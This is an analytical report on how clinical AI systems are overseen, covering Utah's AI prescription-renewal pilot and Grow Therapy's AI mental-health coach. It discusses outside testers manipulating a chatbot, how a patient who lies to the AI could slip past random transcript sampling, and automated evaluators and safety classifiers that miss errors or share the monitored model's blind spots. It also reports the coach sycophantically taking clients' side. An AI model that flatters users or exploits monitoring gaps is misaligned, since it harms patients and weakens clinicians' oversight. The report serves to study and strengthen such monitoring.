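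The 99.2 percent figure also needs caution. Only four of the 500 plans failed to align, so in at least 91 of the roughly 95 cases where the AI and the clinician disagreed about the diagnosis, their plans still counted as aligned. This is possible in urgent care, where several minor infections call for rest, fluids and a follow-up visit if things get worse, so alignment was a much easier test than getting the diagnosis right.

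Most importantly, the study was about a different task. Urgent care patients usually arrive with a new complaint, whereas someone renewing a blood pressure drug may feel fine while their kidney function worsens. A high score in urgent care is weak evidence that the AI would notice that decline. Fortune nevertheless cited the 99.2 percent figure in its coverage of the renewal pilot.

### Patients who try to fool the AI

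Outside security testers also red-teamed Doctronic's AI, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and found potential weaknesses when users try to manipulate it. The Next Web (2026) reported that they tested the company's public chatbot rather than the live Utah renewal system.

The state's AI office replied that the pilot's guardrails greatly reduce the chance of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. The identity check and the photograph of the medication also make the Utah service harder to exploit than an anonymous chat. But the reply about typical users doesn't establish what a determined person could do.

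Random sampling is poorly suited to detecting a trick that is rarely used. Suppose somebody uses one five times in a month when the service handles 10,000 renewals. A random 5 percent sample has about a 23 percent chance of including at least one of the five. If physicians notice 30 percent of the errors they read, the chance that they catch at least one falls to about 7 percent.

The real chance is probably lower, because a person lying to the AI will try to give ordinary answers. If they lie well, the transcript will look like everyone else's, without the odd remark or missing question that an accidental error may leave. Other people can also copy a trick that works, so a month with no cases is weak evidence that the next will have none.

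The company would do better to look for unusual patterns across accounts, compare patients' claims with pharmacy records, and have outsiders attack the live system before each major change.

### How doctors normally renew prescriptions

The Utah Medical Licensing Board objects that every refill requires a new clinical assessment. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners, for example, can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months.

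Regulators replied by pointing to the questions the AI must ask and the requirement that patients also see a physician at regular intervals, in person or by telehealth. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) added that ordinary renewals are often less careful than critics assume. A clinician covering for a colleague may work through a queue of refill requests with little review of recent tests. Telehealth services renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see. A Utah pharmacist can provide an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

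This is a good answer to anyone who assumes every refill involves a full consultation, but the office itself calls the comparison incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The office also accepts that missing information matters most in long-term conditions, the conditions Doctronic's service is for.

The bigger difficulty is that national data on how closely clinicians review each refill are limited, as the office notes. It also notes that people who choose an AI service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. The agreement doesn't require a comparison group, so the pilot could finish without showing whether its patients did better or worse than people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

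Doctronic's defenders also point to patients who would otherwise go without their medicines. The office cites estimates that about 125,000 US deaths a year are associated with patients not taking medicines as prescribed. If the AI helped enough people stay on their drugs, it could do more good than harm even with some bad renewals. At three months the state had no robust evidence of this benefit either, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

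### Access to health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic's AI doesn't see the patient's full medical record. It checks Surescripts, which shows what drugs a patient has received but not their test results. A full record could also include blood pressure readings, allergies, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital note explaining that a specialist had stopped the drug. In the invented lisinopril case, the full record might have revealed the high potassium.

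The office considered three policies:

- Require Doctronic to retrieve the record or hold a free telehealth visit before the AI can renew a drug.
- Require Doctronic to recommend one of these on the patient's first or second visit, but let the patient decline and record the reason.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

It recommended letting patients decline to share their records. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and strictly requiring records could shut out the people the pilot is most likely to help. Recording patients' reasons for declining would also show what stops them from sharing.

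The office's safety argument is weaker. The office said a strict requirement would add little because Doctronic's drug list already excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a common diabetes drug that the office used in the same memorandum as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests matter. The office also proposed blood tests for several other drugs on the list.

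The office's recommendation also relied on a physician reviewing every renewal in phase one. That review is supposed to end, so a patient who declines to share records in phase three may get a renewal that no physician has read, from an AI that never received their test results. The office could have limited its recommendation to phase one and required records once physicians stopped reading every case.

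### Changes to the drug list

The objections led the state to tighten the rules for some drugs. The office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and other drugs of that type. The state's slides later showed that one drug had come off the list, while The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that several had. The Inquirer's count may include drugs that the state's clinical experts had removed before the launch.

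The office proposed that the AI ask a fixed set of questions before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the related drug clopidogrel. The questions would cover unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, recent use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and any planned procedure. A "yes" to any would send the case to a physician. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about 90 days, and have a physician review twice a year after that. The AI could not renew the drug without current lab results on file.

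The office also proposed rules for other drugs. Under these rules, the AI could no longer renew short courses of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone would need a physician visit at 60 days and then every quarter. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

These rules address errors that physicians reading transcripts would find hard to catch. If the AI has to ask about painkillers, reviewers no longer need to notice that the question was missing. Required lab results provide facts the patient may not know. But the office proposed no such questions for lisinopril, so the man taking ibuprofen would still depend on the AI's general review of his other medicines.

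### The dispute over evidence

The American College of Physicians (2026) doesn't accept agreement rates alone as proof of safety. It argues that the cases where a reviewer rejected a recommendation or wanted more information show why physicians need to stay involved.

State regulators instead see these cases as a normal difference of opinion, because in most of them a second physician would have renewed the drug. Either side could be right, and two physicians' opinions can't settle it. The company could find out by getting the information the first physician wanted. If nine patients' lab results all came back normal, the requests were probably too cautious, but if two of the nine were dangerously abnormal, the second physician's approval would look much less reassuring.

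The College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence of safety, including whether the AI wrongly approves or denies refills. The state has started a third-party evaluation and asked for outside validation of Doctronic's data. How fully this meets the College's request depends on what the evaluators check. Confirming that Doctronic calculated its percentages correctly would be useful but would not show that the renewals were safe.

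Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer advocacy group, supported the board's call to suspend the pilot. It warned that physicians under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the AI recommends. The five-month results are some evidence against this, since physicians questioned 9 percent of the AI's recommendations and disagreed with 31 percent of its escalations. But physicians can object in many harmless cases and still miss a dangerous one. Phase one was also small and under public scrutiny.

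Public Citizen asked for records showing when clinicians override the AI, and for medical boards to require enough documentation for an investigation. Doctronic's decision logs and monthly reports to the state partly meet these requests. However, the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. A patient who suspects that a renewal harmed them might therefore have to rely on logs that the company controls.

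The licensing board's complaint that nobody consulted it has had a clearer effect. The state said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. But as of July, the five members of the board overseeing the pilot were all AI specialists, and none were doctors. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the state had since set up a joint working group with the licensing board. The state's slides also list a healthcare advisory group that includes physicians, pharmacists and Mello.

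### Who answers for a mistake

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello credited the pilot's safeguards but argued that its contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injured someone. Doctronic's terms of service made this worse by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limiting damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

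The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals, reasoning that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement and should carry the liability that comes with it. The state's slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. Nolla's later agreement forbids the company from using its terms to limit liability for harm from the AI's authorised outputs. Nolla also had to submit its terms to the state before it opened.

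Utah agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only reliance on the AI is being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This makes sense for phase three, when most renewals will carry the name of someone who never read them. It is less clear whether a physician who reads and approves a renewal in phase one has the same protection, which would give them one less reason to read carefully.

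Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted AI system without the scrutiny it first received. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic hopes to add more drugs once the system has proved safe, possibly including the injectable diabetes drugs it left out at the start. The state would have to approve the additions, but the agreement doesn't require the count of 250 patients to restart when the company adds a drug or changes the AI. A new injectable could therefore join the service in phase three, with physicians reading only 5 to 10 percent of its renewals from the first day.

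## Automated scoring with clinician review of selected conversations

Physicians are due to read a random sample of prescriptions in the last phase of Utah's pilots. Grow Therapy instead uses software to choose most of the conversations that clinicians read from its AI mental health coach.

### How the Grow Therapy system works

According to Scult and colleagues, clinical psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which tell it not to diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan or handle a crisis. It should instead send the client to their therapist or a crisis service. Before each new version goes live, the company tests it on simulated clients. One of them first asks for help with anxiety, then gradually reveals that they are taking more of a prescribed drug than they should.

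During a real conversation, two language models process each client message at the same time. One writes the coach's reply. The other, the safety model, checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If it finds a milder concern, the coach asks whether the client is safe and suggests resources. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again.

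The safety model screens the client's messages for danger, so it offers little protection against a bad reply to an ordinary message. In one of the company's mock conversations, a client complains about a friend who has bipolar disorder. The coach agrees that the friend is behaving badly and suggests that the client distance themselves from the friend. Nothing the client wrote would trigger the safety model.

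The automated evaluator, which reads the whole conversation, did object to this one. It rated the coach "unacceptable" for siding with the client, for giving directive advice and for acting like a friend. In live use the evaluator scores every conversation, but only after the client has read the replies. The scores help decide what the clinicians read:

- Conversations in which the safety model raised a concern have priority.
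- Conversations with low scores have a higher chance of selection, and so do unusually long ones.
- A random sample of the unflagged conversations gives the clinicians something to compare these with.

### How much live monitoring misses

Scult and colleagues don't report how often the safety model paused a conversation, how many dangerous messages it missed, or how quickly therapists responded to alerts. The audit of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, gives a better idea of what a live monitor can miss.

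Ash has a separate classifier to detect suicide risk and self-harm. When Stamatis and colleagues had an AI judge review 20,000 conversations, the judge flagged 456 that the classifier had also flagged and 344 that it hadn't. Clinicians read the 344 and confirmed that 80 involved suicide risk or self-harm. Nobody checked the 456, but even if all of them were genuine, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or 15 percent.

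In 77 of those 80 conversations, Ash itself had given the user crisis resources. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered help. A second safeguard is most useful when it fails on different messages from the first, as happened here.

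### Faults that reviewers found by reading records

The clinicians at Grow Therapy found two faults that led to changes. One was that the safety model tended to send people with panic symptoms to crisis services. Scult and colleagues say that after the company adjusted the thresholds, there were fewer needless interruptions and the model still detected real danger as well as before, but they give no figures.

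The other was the coach's habit of taking the client's side in conflicts. The company traced this to the coach's memory window (how much earlier conversation the model can draw on). Over many turns, the coach accumulated the client's account of a quarrel and increasingly copied the client's feelings about it. Its scores for avoiding sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) improved with a shorter window.

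A reviewer could easily miss this fault in a single conversation, where agreeing with an upset client may look like kindness. The fault is much easier to recognise after ten conversations in which the coach never asks how the other person might see things.

Retrospective review is well suited to recurring patterns like these. A random sample of 500 from a month's roughly 35,000 conversations would include about ten examples of a fault that affects 2 percent of them, but would have only a 1.4 percent chance of including a fault that occurred in a single conversation.

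The company's automated measures might not have detected the sycophancy. The evaluator rated clients' language as more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9 percent of conversations, but a client may well also finish in a better mood when the coach agrees that the friend is to blame.

### What share of the problems the flags capture

Clinicians confirmed lower quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, which is the main evidence for Grow Therapy's method of selecting conversations. Scult and colleagues conclude that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but whether they do depends on how many conversations the evaluator flags.

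Let f be the share of conversations that it flags, and r the rate of problems among the rest. The rate among flagged conversations is then 4r. As a share of all conversations, flagged ones with a problem make up 4r × f and unflagged ones with a problem make up r × (1 − f). The flags capture this share of the total:

4rf / (4rf + r(1 − f)) = 4f / (1 + 3f)

The rate r cancels out, so the result is the same whether problems are common or rare.

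| Share of conversations flagged | Share of problems captured |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% |

If the evaluator flags 5 percent of conversations, it misses about five in six problems. To catch 80 percent of the problems, it would have to flag half of the company's 352,649 conversations.

Scult and colleagues don't give the share flagged, so the true figure could be anywhere in this table. They also don't report how many conversations clinicians read, how many problems they confirmed, or how often the evaluator agreed with them. Without those counts, readers can't tell how precise "about four times" is. All but one author works for or advises Grow Therapy, and the remaining author is collaborating with it on research, so independent figures would be especially useful.

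The ratio could also be too high if clinicians knew which conversations had low scores and looked harder for faults in them. Scult and colleagues don't say whether the scores were hidden. The ratio also concerns quality in general, and the evaluator might be much better or much worse at spotting dangerous replies than mediocre ones.

Clinicians were less likely to find a problem in a low-scoring conversation if the safety model had intervened. Scult and colleagues take this as a sign that the intervention had successfully redirected the conversation. But the evaluator might also give low scores to conversations that stop abruptly, in which case some of these low scores were false alarms.

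An evaluator with a narrower task can do far better than four to one. In the random sample of 600 Ash conversations, the AI judge flagged 11 (under 2 percent), including all six in which clinicians found signs of suicide risk or self-harm. With only six cases, though, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent.

### How evaluators compare with clinicians

Researchers have compared AI judges with clinicians many times since 2024, and have often found good agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 that reported simple agreement with experts, the median was 83 percent. In the ten that reported kappa, the median was 0.78, much higher than physicians usually achieve with each other when they judge the quality of care.

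Agreement with experts was higher when the judge checked specific facts than when it rated counselling. One set of judgements on mental health counselling matched experts 73 percent of the time, and in another study the correlation with experts was only 0.48. Agreement also depended on the choice of expert, as the same judge agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51 percent. Only five of the 54 studies on clinical decisions were mainly about safety and quality.

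When a judge model's scores determine which conversations people read, the errors it misses matter more than its overall agreement. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could identify chatbot answers that left out something a patient needed. It used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a randomly chosen complete one. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5.

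To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90 to 92 percent of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only 24.6 percent of the time. In one case the clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge cited missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who relied on the judge's explanation would not have addressed the clinician's concern. Most of the judges' missed omissions were failures to detect the gap, and most of their false alarms were about gaps that clinicians considered unimportant.

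The best model in this experiment was GPT-5 Mini, and stronger models may do better. But *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found a similar weakness in more capable judges. Afrasyab deleted half of the user's last message from medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would recognise that something was missing or ask about it. Four AI judges and two independent clinicians then rated 50 of the replies.

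The stricter clinician considered 24 of the 50 replies overconfident. GPT-5.5 passed 17 of those 24, and Grok 4.3 passed nine. GPT-5.5's errors were mostly too lenient, as it failed only one reply that this clinician accepted. The two clinicians disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 replies, and the judges did better when measured against the more lenient one. Requiring all four judges to approve a reply still let through eight that the stricter clinician rejected.

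In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three AI judges assessed whether models had given in to simulated emergency patients. Across 95 conversations, the panel agreed almost perfectly with each of two physicians on this question (kappa of at least 0.94). One physician also labelled five conversations as avoidance, where the model neither gave in nor properly refused, and the other labelled ten. The panel never used that label. It counted more conversations as appropriate refusals than either physician did, so it may have classed some evasive replies as appropriate refusals.

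The table shows how differently evaluators can perform. The percentages for incomplete answers follow from the precision and recall that DeLucia and colleagues report.

| What the evaluator looked for | Problems missed | False alarms among acceptable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk or self-harm in Ash conversations | 0 of 6 | 5 of 594 |
| Overconfident replies, judged by GPT-5.5 | 17 of 24 | 1 of 26 |
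| Overconfident replies, judged by Grok 4.3 | 9 of 24 | 2 of 26 |
| Incomplete answers to general health questions, judged by GPT-5 Mini | About 32% | About 37% |
| Incomplete answers on pregnancy and young adults' mental health, judged by GPT-5 Mini | About 7% | About 89% |
| Evasive replies to emergency patients, judged by a panel | All 5, or all 10 | None |

GPT-4.1 produced the reference verdicts for the general health questions by applying clinicians' criteria, which makes that row less reliable. In the row below it, GPT-5 Mini missed few incomplete answers because it flagged nearly everything.

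Some results are more favourable. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), AI judges scored conversations within one point of clinicians 79 to 93 percent of the time and were usually stricter. But agreement was lowest for clinical safety, and a one-point difference could decide whether anyone reads a conversation. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 rated communication skills about as consistently as individual human raters.

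An AI judge can also compare better with clinicians for reasons that have little to do with the judge. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) measured how similarly raters ranked AI output. In the first four experiments, clinicians agreed with each other more than with the AI judge (median correlations of 0.47 to 0.57, compared with 0.34 to 0.44). In the last three, their agreement with the AI judge was 0.42 to 0.46. This closed the gap partly because agreement between clinicians had fallen to 0.38 to 0.43, since most of the notes were now good and hard to rank.

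A company therefore needs to test its evaluator separately for each kind of problem, because an evaluator that scores well at recognising empathy may still fail to notice a missing question about suicide. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends separate testing for medical opinions, citing a comparison in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

### Blind spots that models share

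An evaluator is least useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If the coach takes the client's side because its training rewarded warm, agreeable replies, an evaluator with similar training may rate the same reply highly for empathy. Scult and colleagues call their safety model independent and their evaluator separate, but they don't name the models or say whether either comes from the same developer as the coach's model.

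Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from similar weaknesses. As a rough analogy, suppose a coach and an evaluator each err in 20 percent of difficult situations. If their errors were independent, both would err in the same 4 percent of situations, and the evaluator would miss a fifth of the coach's errors. With a correlation of 0.36, both err in the same 9.8 percent, and the evaluator misses nearly half of the coach's errors.

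Buying the evaluator from a different developer may not solve this. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on simple true-or-false claims with 15 models, using signals from inside the models. With one method of reading the signals, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher for models from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for models from the same family.

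In the example with the coach, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of errors missed from 49 to 41 percent. Halving the evaluator's error rate would reduce it to 32 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36. Accuracy on the task may therefore matter more than the developer when choosing an evaluator.

Models' errors don't necessarily become more independent as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same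 trend with a different measure.

AI judges can also favour their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that this bias could shift a model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to ten points. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, two of the main things an evaluator of a mental health coach has to assess, than for criteria about accuracy. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

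Some shared errors can be detected without a clinician. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. Someone checking the coach's evaluator could ask it, on separate occasions, whether the coach challenged the client's account and whether the coach left it unchallenged. If it answered yes to both, one answer would be wrong. But an evaluator that consistently reports that the coach offered a challenge when it did not would pass this test, so people still need to read some of the conversations it approved.

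### What hospitals have published

Hospitals are also using AI at a scale that makes full review difficult, but they have published more about its use than about its errors. Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals, searches a patient's record and answers clinicians' questions with links to the source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks in 11 months.

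Duke logs every Scout task, partly for safety monitoring. The study reports who used Scout, for what and at what cost, but it didn't reassess the quality of the answers. The evidence on quality comes from an earlier randomised trial, in which reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found none invented. By the rule of three, the true rate of invented claims could still be as high as 1.6 percent. The trial also took place before the system-wide launch, which brought in 1,768 new users in 29 days.

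Other hospitals have asked the clinicians who use a tool to report its errors. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that the AI drafted, or 4.7 percent, according to Taylor. Stanford (2026) describes a pilot in which doctors gave feedback on 100 AI summaries of hospital stays. Both pilots are useful checks on a new tool, but neither shows whether the tool's error rate changed over the following year.

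*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes a way to keep testing these tools after launch, using new questions generated from patient records. The models tested rarely invented facts but often left out relevant ones, especially when the answer was scattered across the record.

A clinic without the staff for this could have the clinician write a brief note before looking at the AI's version in about one visit in 20, as *Beyond Time Saved* suggests. Comparing the two can reveal omissions the clinician would have overlooked while reading a fluent draft.

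### Whether reading less is safer

Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians review every output may make patients less safe. Even if they are right that attention fades when errors are rare, reviewing only a selection may not catch more errors. The capture formula lets us compare the two approaches.

Suppose clinicians who read every conversation notice 30 percent of the problems. If the evaluator flags 5 percent of conversations, clinicians who read only those can find at most 17 percent of all problems, even if they miss nothing in what they read. Selective reading would then catch more than full review only if fatigue caused the full reviewers to notice fewer than 17 percent. If the evaluator flags 30 percent of conversations, selective readers would match full review by noticing just under half of the problems in the conversations they read. That seems possible, since they would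 have more time for each conversation and would see problems more often.

A much stronger argument for selection is that it saves reviewers time. Reading only the flagged 5 percent takes a twentieth of the time needed to read every conversation and, with equal attention, finds about three and a half times as many problems per hour. A company with a fixed number of reviewers should therefore start with flagged conversations. It should also acknowledge that it is accepting some missed problems so that it can afford to run the service.

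Full review before each reply would also make clients wait a long time, and some would probably switch to a general chatbot with no therapist involved. A fair comparison would have to include their outcomes.

### Who decides what people see

One objection to this arrangement is that an AI selects which of another AI's conversations people read. If the evaluator scores flattery as empathy, clinicians will see few flattering replies and may conclude that the coach rarely gives them.

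At Grow Therapy, conversations can reach human readers without an AI selecting them. Clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations and others chosen by length, and therapists can open their own clients' transcripts. These checks are enough to expose a common fault. But a random sample may contain no examples of a rare fault for months, so whether anyone sees one will depend mostly on the evaluator and the safety model.

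The company also uses clinicians' findings to recalibrate the evaluator, which should improve it on the kinds of problems clinicians see. But if the evaluator selects most of the conversations they read, it will get less correction on the problems it overlooks. The company should therefore reserve part of the reviewers' workload for the random sample, so that they still read it in months with many flags.

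Scult and colleagues advise therapists considering an AI tool to look for growing agreement between its automated scores and its human reviewers. Agreement could grow because the automated evaluator is learning from clinicians, or because clinicians have started to defer to the scores. To tell these apart, the company could hide the scores until the clinician has recorded a judgement, and publish results separately for flagged and unflagged conversations.
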